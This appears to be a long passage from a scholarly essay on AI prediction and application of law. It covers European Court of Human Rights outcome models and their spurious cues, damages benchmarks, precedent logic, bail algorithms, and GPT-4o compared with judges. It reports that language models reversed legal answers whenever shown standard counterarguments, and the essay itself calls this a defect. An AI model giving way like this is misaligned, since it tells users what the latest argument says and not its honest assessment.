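Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff draft the facts as the case proceeds and finalise them only after the judges have decided. One co-author, an expert on the Court, says it can highlight the authorities' failures when it is going to find a violation and their efforts when it is not. It may also pick out facts that make a case look more or less like an existing precedent. A University of Groningen team that repeated the 2016 experiment on more cases took a different view. They pointed out that the Court sends the government a statement of the facts years before the judgment, and held that this statement stays the same. Comparing it with the facts in the final judgment, for a sample of cases, would help to settle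 whether they change.

Researchers have reported predicting the rulings of France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, with 97 percent accuracy or more. *The Judge Variable* suggests that the wording of the rulings may have revealed the outcomes. The court typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it is going to reject the appeal and with "alors que" when it is going to overturn the ruling below, so a model can learn to tell the outcomes apart without learning any law.

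Pasquale and Cashwell made the same objection to the Strasbourg study. They likened it to predicting whether a judge had cereal for breakfast using a report on the nutrients in the food on her plate. The comparison is fair for a model with access to the "Law" section but harsh for one limited to the facts, which may contain clues to the result without giving it.

Even accurate predictions from perfectly neutral facts would not show which theory is right, because formalists also expect facts to predict results. If every judge in Wyoming applied the state's rule mechanically, a model that knew only where the car had crashed could predict the choice of law perfectly. Many of the topics in the 2016 study could likewise reflect judges applying rules. Long prison sentences counted against a violation of Article 3, and a state's failure to enforce its own courts' judgments counted towards a violation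 of Article 6. Aletras and colleagues note that both patterns match well-established case-law. But a judge who reacted to the facts and cited the case-law afterwards would produce the same patterns as one who followed it. To tell these judges apart, researchers have to vary facts that the law treats as irrelevant and keep everything else the same, as Spamann and Klöhn did with their war crimes appeal.

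Some of the model's correct answers had little to do with either theory. In cases such as *Buldan v. Turkey*, someone had died, and the applicants complained mainly under Article 2, the right to life, with Article 3 as a secondary claim. The Court concentrates on Article 2 and rarely examines Article 3 separately. The model correctly predicted no violation of Article 3, but that reflected how the Court organises its work.

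The selection of cases also limits what the study can show. Aletras and colleagues suggest that the legal reasons may already have been inconclusive in disputes that get past the national courts and the Court's own filtering. That would not contradict the realists, whose claim was about litigated cases, but the finding would then tell us little about easier ones. But the cases that get through may not all be hard. Many are repetitive, and for some articles the Court nearly always finds a violation, a pattern that is not visible in the 2016 study's balanced data.

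### Later cases and real proportions

The Groningen team built models for nine articles and left out the "Law" section. They could not reproduce the 2016 results because Aletras and colleagues had not published the case numbers. Similar methods gave lower scores. With 1,942 cases on the original three articles, the team reached 77 percent accuracy, and their average for all nine was 75 percent.

They then trained models on older judgments and tested them on later ones, because a court that wanted advice would have only earlier judgments to go on. Randomly splitting the cases mixes up the years, so a model can learn from a 2015 judgment and use it to "predict" one from 2010. With the years kept in order, average accuracy for the three articles fell to between 58 and 68 percent, and it fell further when the gap between the training and test cases was longer. Smaller training sets do not explain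 most of the drop, because models trained on a random sample of the same size, with the years mixed, were almost as accurate as those trained on the full set. Having less training data may explain part of the drop in the most demanding version, which trained on cases up to 2005 and tested on cases from 2016 and 2017.

Changes in doctrine are one likely cause. For example, a model trained on judgments up to 2005 would have learned from years when the Court still used the *Pellegrin* test, which it replaced in 2007.

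In the Groningen team's most striking result, a model given only the surnames of the judges hearing a case was right 65 percent of the time. The team concluded that the judges influence the decision "to a large extent", and *The Judge Variable* cites this as striking evidence that a judge's identity matters. A simpler explanation is that the surnames carry other information about the case. The judge from the state accused of the violation always sits on the case, so the surnames usually reveal which state that is. Judges also serve for limited periods, so the surnames give a rough date as well. The model may have learned something like the toy model's weight for state X from the judges' names.

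Another weakness of these studies was that none had tested its models on violations and non-violations in the proportions in which they really occur. To fix this, O'Sullivan and Beel (2019) did so for 12 articles in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, and their models were right 68.8 percent of the time. A rule that always predicted the most common past outcome for the article, usually "violation", was right 86.7 percent of the time, and 91 percent of the time for Article 6 alone.

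That does not make the rule a better adviser, because a judge would learn nothing from an assistant that always predicted a violation, however often it was right. A model that can sort cases might still help court staff decide which to handle first, as Aletras and colleagues had proposed. O'Sullivan and Beel think their models could do this, because few of the cases the models flagged as violations turned out not to be. But where 91 percent of cases are violations, flagging cases at random would also be right about 91 percent of the time.

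The proposal also concerns a very different set of cases. Most applications never reach a judgment, so violations are common among the cases the researchers studied but rare in the queue. These scores don't show how well the models would find them there.

### What the models were relying on

In 2019 Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras turned to neural networks, which learn their own features from text, and used a larger collection of about 11,000 cases. Their best model scored 82 percent, according to *The Judge Variable*.

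Santosh and colleagues trained a similar network on the same collection and examined what it based its predictions on. They found that about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible applications, which the collection counted as non-violations although the Court had never examined their merits. Inadmissibility decisions have a different layout from judgments. The facts in a decision nearly always open with a set sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative, whereas a judgment gives that information earlier, under "Procedure", which the collection left out. Paragraph numbers run on through the document, so the facts in a judgment also start at a higher number.

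A model could therefore often recognise an inadmissible case from a paragraph number or the word "represented". When the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, their network's score, which averages its performance on the two outcomes, fell from 81 to 51. When they inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case where the Court had found a violation, trained models switched their prediction. A network trained without the paragraph numbers scored 83, so the text contained other useful signals, but not necessarily legal ones.

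The researchers then tried to remove the misleading signals. They used a simple model to find the words that best separated the outcomes, and their expert sorted these into legally relevant and spurious ones. During training, extra components predicted the state involved, the length of the facts and the spurious words present from the network's internal representation of each case. The training procedure penalised the network when these predictions were correct.

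In the toy model, this would push the weight for state X towards zero. Deleting the feature would not be enough, because other words can reveal the state. In the Groningen team's model for the right to life, "Chechen Republic" was an important sign of a violation.

After this treatment the network predicted outcomes as well as before, with a score of 81.5. To check whether it now relied on the right passages, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced its answers with those their expert had marked as relevant. Paragraphs chosen at random matched the expert's 28 percent of the time, the original network's 30 percent, and the corrected network's 34 percent. The comparison used one expert and a small number of cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the original network was usually right about the outcome but chose relevant paragraphs hardly better than chance, so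 it would give a judge poor advice about which facts mattered.

Some of the same researchers later built a system that retrieves earlier cases with similar facts and takes their outcomes into account, described in *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights* (Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues, 2024). The score rose from 62 to 68 on a measure that compares cases where the Court found a violation of an article with cases where the applicant had alleged one but the Court disagreed. Across the tests, scores rose most for rarely invoked articles.

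The earlier cases are precedents only in a loose sense, because the system uses their facts and outcomes but not their reasoning. It gives a Grand Chamber judgment no more weight than a routine one with equally similar facts. The researchers describe the task as "retrospective classification", because the Court does not usually finalise the facts until the outcome is known.

### Individual judges and ordinary lawsuits

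*The Judge Variable* used 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate to test whether individual judges have habits that a model can learn. The surname experiment could not show this. The study trained one model for each of 13 judges who each had more than 300 rulings, and a general model on the other judges' rulings. A language model extracted features such as what each parent had asked for and whether there was a history of abuse. Standard classifiers then used these features to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. In France, profiling judges by name is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so the study used pseudonyms.

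The study describes the single-judge models as "consistently" more accurate, with a top score of 92.9 against 82.6 for the general model, but in one run with a standard method, four of the 13 single-judge models scored below the general model, and in a second run two did. The runs differed in how the study rebalanced the three outcomes in the training data, and this moved one judge's score from 76 to 86. Each judge's test set contained only 62 to 165 rulings, so a few cases could produce gaps of this size.

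The data also has problems. Courts rule separately on each child, and there were almost twice as many rulings as cases. Unless the study kept siblings together when it set aside its test rulings, a model could have learned the answer for one child from the ruling on a sibling. The features also came from the judgments, and one feature, whether each parent was fit to care for the child, is partly the judge's own conclusion.

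The study may still be right about custody. It examines custody because French law lists factors for the judge to consider without assigning them weights. A formalist could readily accept that judges differ in how they use that discretion. Evidence of personal habits where judges have discretion does not show that they would also depart from a fixed rule like Wyoming's.

A much larger study found a smaller role for individual judges. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, examined 102,721 civil cases from 12 US states. At each new filing, their model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the documents filed so far. They tested it on cases later than those in its training data. This design avoids the main weaknesses of the Strasbourg studies, since nobody writing those documents knew how the case would end.

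The model was right 61 percent of the time, against 45 percent for always predicting a settlement. Its most useful information was how similar earlier cases had ended. Knowing the judge and the law firms added little once the model had those outcomes and the case documents, although the earlier outcomes may already reflect a judge's influence.

Some cases were much easier to predict than others. For about one filing in twenty, the model assigned a probability above 90 percent to a win or a loss, and it was right in at least 95 percent of those cases. In the most uncertain cases, richer information about the facts and the people involved did not improve the predictions. Lera and colleagues cannot say whether those cases are uncertain because the law does not settle them or because the parties know things that are not in the record. Only the first explanation would support the realists. Either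 way, such forecasts would be most reliable in the easily predicted cases, where a judge probably needs them least.

### Predicting damages

Prediction seems better suited to compensation. The Strasbourg court has no published formula for what it awards for suffering and humiliation, and decides the amount on an "equitable basis". An assistant that applies doctrine therefore cannot derive a figure from the stated law. A judge who wants to treat similar applicants equally has to look at what others received.

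*How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 14,575 judgments. Aletras, who led the 2016 study, is a co-author. The models get the facts, the articles violated and details such as the state and the year, but not the amount the applicant claimed or the Court's reasons for its award. The training cases run up to July 2019, and the test cases date from December 2021 to March 2026.

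The best model, which used decision trees, was wrong by €9,881 on average. That was only about 10 percent better than always guessing the median award from the training cases, which was wrong by €11,006 on average. The awards were hard to predict partly because the Court awarded nothing in a third of the test cases and very large sums in a few.

Language models mostly did worse than guessing the same amount for every case. GPT-5.4 was wrong by €25,438 on average with a simple prompt, and by €16,266 with a prompt that guided it through the relevant considerations. In the main results, only one of the prompted models beat the constant guess, by about €220. Some of the largest errors came from models multiplying an amount by the number of applicants. In one case with 195 applicants, the Court awarded €7,500 in total, and a version of the Qwen model predicted €1.5 million.

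The researchers also measured how AI agents perform when the input gives away the answer. They gave two agents the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning on compensation. One agent's average error fell from €18,220 to €8,810, and it went from almost never recognising cases with no award to almost always recognising them. The other improved by nearly as much. Anyone who saw only the scores from this test might have thought the agents were good at valuing injuries.

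Pu and colleagues say that their test measures agreement with the Court's practice, not legal correctness, since several amounts may be defensible on the same facts. That makes one of their simpler methods attractive for a judge. It finds earlier cases that resemble the new one and involve at least one of the same articles, then takes the median of their awards. The best version was wrong by about €10,200 on average, which was not significantly worse than the best model's error. An assistant built this way could show the judge the cases behind the figure, so she could read them and decide whether they were comparable.

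## Building an assistant that applies doctrine

Developers of an assistant that applies doctrine can write the doctrine by hand as a formal model. If a statute makes one measurable fact decisive, they can train a system to predict that fact. They can also give a language model the statute and the precedents, with instructions for using them. This last approach takes the least work but makes the least of the doctrine explicit.

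### Writing the doctrine out

Fixed rules are easy to program. A programmer could write Wyoming's rule and the Kansas cap in a few lines: find the state where the crash happened, apply that state's law, and if it caps this kind of damages, award the smaller of the cap and the loss. Tax law contains many rules of this sort. *OpenExempt* (2026) describes Catala, a programming language for turning tax statutes into executable code. Catala ranks rules by priority, so an exception can override the general rule.

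Much of the law that people litigate is looser than that. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) gives the example of American trade secrets law, the field that researchers on legal reasoning programs have studied most. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, lists six considerations for deciding whether information is a trade secret, including the measures the owner took to guard it and how easily others could acquire or duplicate it. The list assigns no weights, and no single consideration is enough to settle the matter. Courts work out how to apply the considerations case by case. In *Technicon Data Systems v. Curtis 1000*, for example, a Delaware court held that information was not readily ascertainable because reproducing it had taken over 2,000 hours and still had not yielded a fully working product.

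HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987, and its successor CATO handled this kind of law by arguing from precedents. CATO has a list of thirteen factors for each side and treats a case as the set of factors present in it, as *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains. It builds an argument in three moves:

1. For one side, it cites a precedent that this side's counterpart won and that shares factors with the new case.
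2. For the opponent, it points to a difference that makes the new case weaker than the precedent, or cites a counterexample, a case at least as similar that went the other way.
3. For the first side again, it plays down the difference, perhaps because another factor makes up for it, or distinguishes the counterexample.

CATO was a tutoring system that did not predict who would win, according to *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024). Later programs predicted outcomes by splitting a case into issues and arguing each one separately. A judge might prefer CATO, since it would give her the best argument from precedent for each party and leave the decision to her.

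### What one precedent settles

An assistant that can argue from precedents still needs a way to tell when one binds. The philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon offered a precise test in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*. On their account, every decision shows how a court weighed the reasons on each side, and later courts must not contradict that weighing.

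*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) defines a decided case as the factors present, the winner, and the court's stated reason, which is a set of factors favouring the winner. The decision establishes that this reason, or any larger set of factors that contains it and favours the winner, outweighs any set of the factors that favoured the loser in that case. A later court may decide as it likes, as long as its own decision does not reverse one of these rankings.

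*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, an Alabama case from 1987, shows what this involves. The court noted that judges had protected information as a trade secret even when competitors could easily have duplicated it. Collenette and colleagues read this as a preference for the owner's security measures over the possibility of reverse engineering (working out the secret from the finished product). Suppose those were the only two factors, and the court ruled for the owner because of the security measures. The ranking is then {could be reverse-engineered} < {security measures}. Here is how it constrains four later cases:

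| Later case | What *Mason* forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures; the product could be reverse-engineered | A ruling for the defendant | A ruling for the owner |
| The same, and the defendant bribed the owner's employee | A ruling for the defendant | A ruling for the owner |
| Security measures; the product could be reverse-engineered, and the defendant did reverse-engineer it | A ruling for the defendant merely because it was possible | A ruling for the owner, or for the defendant because it actually happened |
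| No security measures; a bribe; the product could be reverse-engineered | Nothing | A ruling for either side |

In the third case, the defendant did reverse-engineer the information, a reason that was absent from *Mason*. CATO's list separates this factor from whether someone could reverse-engineer the information, as *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) points out. A court that relied on the new factor would add the ranking {security measures} < {was reverse-engineered}, which is compatible with the old one. If it instead ruled for the owner because of the security measures, later courts could no longer distinguish the precedent by citing actual reverse engineering alone. Each decision therefore narrows the freedom that earlier ones left. According to Horty (2025), a theory of the common law has to explain this mixture of constraint and freedom.

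This account relies on the reason the court gave, and a legal realist will wonder whether it should. An alternative, which Horty calls the result model, ignores stated reasons. Suppose the defendant in *Mason* had also bribed an employee, but the court cited only the security measures. A later case has the security measures and the same ease of copying, but no bribe. On Horty and Bench-Capon's account, the owner must win, because the court's reason applies and nothing new favors the defendant. On the result model, either side may win, because without the bribe the owner's case is weaker than it was in *Mason*.

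Courts sometimes treat precedents the second way. Llewellyn described how a later court can narrow an earlier ruling, in the extreme case to its particular facts. Mullins proves that if courts may do this without limit, the account based on reasons collapses into the result model. He would treat the practice as a restricted form of overruling, with its own constraints. To encode precedents, the makers of an assistant therefore have to take a position on how far a court may rewrite them, and lawyers disagree about that.

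Precedents can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one earlier case requires a ruling for the plaintiff and another a ruling for the defendant. The factors alone cannot resolve the conflict. A lawyer would ask which court decided each case and when, but the basic models don't include that information.

### A model of the right to a fair trial

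Bench-Capon and his colleagues in Liverpool have built a larger model of this kind for Article 6 of the European Convention. They based it on lawyers' guides to the article and the advice of an expert on the Strasbourg court. It is a tree. At the top is the verdict, violation or no violation, and below it are the issues, such as whether the trial was fair and public. Each issue branches into factors, and each branch ends in a question that a lawyer who knows the case should be able to answer, such as whether the authorities kept the defendant from seeing a lawyer. The program works from the bottom up:

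1. A user answers the questions, and the program records which factors are present.
2. It resolves each issue by a condition that depends only on the branches directly below it. A trial was fair and public only if it took a reasonable time, took place in public before an independent and impartial tribunal, gave the parties equal opportunities and access to a court, and respected legal certainty.
3. It combines the issues into a verdict and prints its reasoning line by line.

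Collenette and colleagues report 97 percent accuracy over 40 cases. In the main test, on 30 new cases, the program made one mistake, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*. By reading the program's printed reasoning, they traced it directly to one factor they had entered wrongly. Santosh and colleagues, by contrast, needed a series of experiments to discover that their neural network was relying on the word "represented".

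Collenette and colleagues compare their result with the 84 percent that Aletras and colleagues reached on Article 6, but their program left more of the work to people. The Liverpool team read published judgments and entered the factors by hand. Whether a trial took a "reasonable time" is often the whole dispute, and the team could take the Court's answer from the judgment. The test shows that the tree combines such answers correctly, but it gives little idea of how the program would do in a case the Court had not yet decided, where the user would have to answer the questions herself. The team acknowledges that the model offers no guidance on how to answer them. Researchers have since annotated 695 Article 6 cases to help train models that can suggest the factors.

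The team then built a tool for checking admissibility, where the Court's requirements are more formal. For instance, if a user reports that the applicant is neither a person nor a legal entity, the program advises against submitting the case and explains why. Fourteen lawyers who work with the Court tried it, and most thought it would save them time. One wanted it to cite the key cases behind each reason.

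The same tool shows how easily an explicit model can be updated when the law changes. It was built on a rule that gave applicants six months after the final national decision to apply. The limit is now four months, so someone has to change one number. A model trained on old outcomes would keep treating an application made five months after the decision as in time until its training data included enough new decisions.

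Collenette and colleagues blame this kind of lag for the poor record of JURI Says, a machine-learning system that predicts new Strasbourg judgments as they come out. Its predictions were right only 55.9 percent of the time over a year. But its monthly accuracy during 2021 ranged from 48.9 to 87.2 percent. The law cannot have changed that fast, so much of the variation must have had other causes.

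### Predicting the fact the law asks about

Sometimes doctrine makes a judge's decision depend on a prediction that can later be checked. When New York judges decided whether to jail a defendant before trial, the legal test was flight risk, the chance that the defendant would not return to court. An assistant trained on the judges' bail decisions would learn whom they tended to jail, including the people they misjudged. Training it on which defendants returned to court would teach it to estimate flight risk itself.

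Researchers tried this in 2018 with records of New York bail decisions. They trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated jailing those with the highest predicted risk. One version of this policy jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people than the judges had, with no increase in crime. Another jailed as many people as the judges had and cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, with declines in every category, including violent crime. The policy could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

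These figures come from a simulation, which is hard to produce because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose two men have identical records on paper. The judge releases one, whose family has come to court, and jails the other, who has told a clerk that he plans to leave the state. The data will show only that a man with this record returned to court. An algorithm trained on the data would recommend releasing both men, and the second man's detention would appear needless. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

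The bail researchers dealt with the missing outcomes for jailed defendants partly by using the near-random way in which courts assign cases to judges. A lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one 80, even though chance gives them similar defendants. The algorithm can then choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record. If fewer of the remaining 80 abscond than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge did, and the comparison uses only recorded outcomes. This method cannot cover people whom even the lenient judge would not release.

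Judges may also have been pursuing aims that the algorithm ignored, such as preventing violence. A formalist can answer that if the law lets judges consider only flight risk, an assistant that applies doctrine should ignore those other aims. But the test still left judges to decide how high the risk had to be. Two assistants could apply the same law to the same predictions, one recommending jail at a 20 percent chance of flight and the other at 40 percent, and they would jail very different numbers of people.

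Few disputes depend on a single number. No later event will show whether Kansas law governed the Wyoming trial or whether a prison's conditions were degrading. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns against assuming that a system that predicts facts well is suited to supporting judgments about rules. Courts already use predictions of reoffending when deciding bail, sentences and probation. In sentencing, the risk of another offence is at most one consideration among several, and a precise figure for it may draw attention away from those without a figure.

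The method can still help with parts of a larger question. After *Technicon*, for example, it matters in a trade secrets case how long a competent engineer would need to copy the product. That time is measurable, so a model could estimate it while the judge or a formal model handled the rest.

### A language model with the law in front of it

Writing a tree for every field of law would take years, but a language model can work directly from the legal texts. In one controlled experiment, Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than federal judges did. The makers of an assistant then have to design the prompt. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax law questions, contains a good example, which tells the model to use only the statute and facts supplied, to treat the statute as controlling even if it differs from what the model learned in training, and to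 apply definitions exactly as written.

For the Wyoming case, a court could supply the state's choice-of-law precedents, the Kansas statute and the findings of fact, and prescribe an order of steps:

1. State where the accident happened, citing the finding.
2. Identify the state whose law governs, citing the precedent.
3. Quote any provision of that law that limits damages for pain and disfigurement, and say whether it covers this claim.
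4. Calculate the award.
5. List any point that the materials do not settle.

The order is meant to stop the injuries from influencing the choice of law, but it can't guarantee this, because the model will have read about them before it starts the first step.

Telling the model to rely only on the supplied text can also cause errors. If a clerk supplied the Kansas statute without the 2019 ruling that struck down the cap, an assistant following that instruction would recommend $250,000 under a provision no longer in force. A model allowed to draw on its training might supply the missing ruling, but it might also invent one. It is safer to keep the restriction and have a person check that the materials are complete.

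Some researchers combine a language model with the older methods. *Imprompt* (2026) turns provisions of the US tax code into functions, small programs with a defined task, which a language model then carries out. It compares this with asking the model the question directly. The code does not cover every step. A function may return a dollar amount when the question is whether a statement about the statute is true, so the model has to convert the amount into a true-or-false answer. A similar system for trade secrets could use a language model to identify the factors and a formal model of precedent to draw the conclusion. The language model would need to distinguish "could be reverse-engineered" from "was reverse-engineered", because the permissible rulings in the third case in the table depend on the difference.

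### Where the judgment goes

All these designs face the objection that applying doctrine requires judgment. Someone had to decide which issues the Article 6 tree should contain, and someone has to answer the question about reasonable time. These decisions are harder to see with a language model. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which AI can move moral and political choices to a different stage of a decision, or to different people, but cannot remove them.

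Their simplest example uses the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from quartering soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked whether it also stops a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT said it does not, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude said it does, because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion. Neither system had instructions about whether to prefer the amendment's wording or its purpose.

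Coan and Surden also had both systems decide two recent Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action in university admissions. When given no method of interpretation, both followed the existing precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. They did the same when told to decide as liberal judges who read the Constitution as a living document. When told to apply originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when adopted, both overruled the precedents. According to the full article, *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, both systems reversed themselves every time Coan and Surden presented standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could make.

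These results point to two separate problems. The first is that whoever writes the instruction may be deciding the case. For a court's assistant, that could be a software company or a hurried clerk. Reaching originalist conclusions when told to be an originalist is not a defect in a model, because human judges who hold that view often reach them too. People can read and argue about a written instruction, unlike a judge's unspoken leanings, and a court could adopt one prompt for all its judges and publish it. The second problem is that a model also makes choices when the prompt is silent, as with the governor, and a shared, published prompt would not help with those.

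An assistant that reverses its answer under mild pressure is defective, whatever one's view of legal interpretation. If it agrees with the most recent argument, it repeats either the judge's own view or that of the better-written brief.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) make a related criticism of judges and scholars who hope that language models can supply objective evidence of what legal words ordinarily mean. They argue that applying a legal term is inherently normative, so no amount of data about usage can do it for the judge, and that finding the meaning of laws in a mass of ordinary people's text has no democratic legitimacy. This is persuasive for terms like "reasonable time" or "degrading", but it matters much less for the place of an accident. As with Hart's toy car, an assistant should leave open questions to the judge, and the fifth step in the Wyoming prompt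 is meant to make it do so. But a model may not reliably recognize an open question, since the two systems gave opposite answers to the question about the governor and ChatGPT answered confidently.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein re-examined published experiments in which lawyers and judges had used language models to interpret contracts and statutes. They found the answers unreliable, because small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of the question could change them, often in ways that would have altered the result of the case. They compare the method to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. They also argue that even a perfectly repeatable answer would be useless if it measured the wrong thing, and that a persuasive opinion doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound, because a model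 can write one without doing the work that normally goes into it.

Part of that work can still happen when a human judge is in charge, because she can follow the steps, check each citation and reject the conclusion. But judges do not always use the tools that way. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite research in a Chinese court where judges settled on an outcome first and then prompted a language model to justify it. An assistant designed to apply doctrine then supplies a legal justification whatever the judge's actual reasons were, as the legal realists said judicial opinions had always done.

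### One question, different answers

An assistant that applies the law should at least give the same answer when a judge asks the same question twice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this on 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. A language model summarised each case in five paragraphs: three of facts and one for each side's best arguments. It also changed the names so that the models being tested would not recognise the case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then asked each of three models every question 20 times. They set the models' "temperature" to zero; this setting controls the randomness in a model's choice of words.

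They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. The companies do not reveal enough for outsiders to establish the cause. It may be tiny rounding differences that arise when computers do the same sums in a different order or on different hardware.

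A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The models had weighted the arguments differently. In one commercial speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied between runs.

The data do not support treating a model's instability as a sign that the law is open. If the three models had been unstable independently of one another, all three would have been unstable on about 11.5 questions. The actual number was 24, which is more than chance would produce, but most of the instability was specific to the particular model and had little to do with the question. A steady answer does not mean that the law is clear, either. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on almost nine tenths of these questions, although every one of them had divided a panel of judges,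 and it agreed with the court only 53 percent of the time.

The questions were designed to be difficult, so the percentages probably overstate how often a model would waver in ordinary litigation. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that they required considering all the issues in a case rather than interpreting a single phrase. Each step in the Wyoming prompt is closer to the narrower task. But judges may be most inclined to consult a model when a case is hard. The US appellate judge who asked whether a trampoline was "landscaping" had already struggled with the question for hours.

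Nielsen and colleagues recommend software that runs a question many times, shows the answers side by side and keeps a record. An ordinary chat window shows one answer and hides the variation behind it, and a single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's thinking. A judge who saw 14 answers for one party and six for the other would know not to rely on any of them. Using more than one model would also help. In the 2025 study, pairs of models agreed 70 to 79 percent of the time, so a judge using only one would have missed a good deal of disagreement.

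How much of this applies to the models of 2026 is uncertain. Coan and Surden used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models all date from 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, and the 2025 study already showed a sign of progress on stability. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28 percent), compared with 43 percent for GPT-4o, even though o1's temperature was fixed at a setting that encourages variation. The old percentages and the finding that models readily gave way to a student's counterargument should not be quoted as descriptions of current systems.

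Other parts of the criticism apply however capable the model is. Someone must still choose between the amendment's wording and its purpose, and better reasoning does not remove rounding differences between servers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme have published their questions and code, so a court considering an assistant can run the same test on the model it would use, preferably with some easier cases added.

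## Experiments that put language models and federal judges to the same case

Companies did not design general-purpose language models to match courts' past decisions or to apply doctrine, but judges use them anyway. Posner and Saran tested which of the two the models come closer to doing, using two cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. Each case came in several versions that differed only in the law or in personal details about the parties, so Posner and Saran could see what changed a decision. The models worked from largely the same documents as the judges.

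### A war crimes appeal

The first case comes from Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with 31 judges and is based on the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić. He was the highest-ranking officer in the Yugoslav army and gave substantial support to the Bosnian Serb army while it was attacking Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting the Bosnian Serb army's crimes, but its appeals chamber overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that his support was "specifically directed" at those crimes. In the experiment, each judge had less than an hour to decide a similar appeal.

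Each judge received one of two real precedents. One held that aiding and abetting does not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and the other held that it does, which supported reversal. Neither was binding, but judges who give weight to precedent should uphold more convictions with the first than with the second. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. A judge could perhaps treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant had intended during the war, but none gave that as a reason.

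The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges, and the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to have the larger effect. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 elite American law students and got the opposite of the judges' result, which they reported in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

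Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times on GPT-4o. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could process at once, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. It received the agreed facts and both sides' briefs in full. The table shows the rates at which each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

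| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld 98 percent of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76 percent when it did not. The students' rate fell further, from 92 to 60 percent. The defendant's character made no significant difference to either. The judges upheld 93 percent of convictions for Vuković and 56 percent for Horvat. (This gap is smaller than the 45 points in the original report, probably because Posner and Saran used corrected data. Three judges had voted to reverse although their reasons showed that they meant to affirm.)

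GPT-4o followed precedent more than the judges did, but when the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld the conviction in 38 of 50 runs. A judge who consulted it in that situation would usually have received advice to go against the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, since most real appeals fail.

Almost all of the difference in how judges treated the two defendants came from the versions where the precedent supported conviction. In those versions, four of ten judges upheld the conviction of Horvat, the sympathetic defendant, while all seven upheld Vuković's. A precedent for reversal would have given judges a legal ground to free Horvat, yet five of the six judges who had one upheld his conviction. Neither law nor sympathy explains this. Posner and Saran call it an anomaly and suggest that the small sample may be responsible. The most quoted result of their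 study, that GPT-4o upheld Horvat's conviction 60 percentage points more often than judges did when the precedent supported it, also rests on a small sample of ten judges.

A larger experiment makes the judges' indifference to precedent more credible. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries, including France, India, China and the United States. The effect of precedent was "barely detectable", and they estimated that it was smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, a review of the field, Holste and Spamann (2023) found that few experiments had tested the effect of law directly, and that those few found it "puzzlingly weak".

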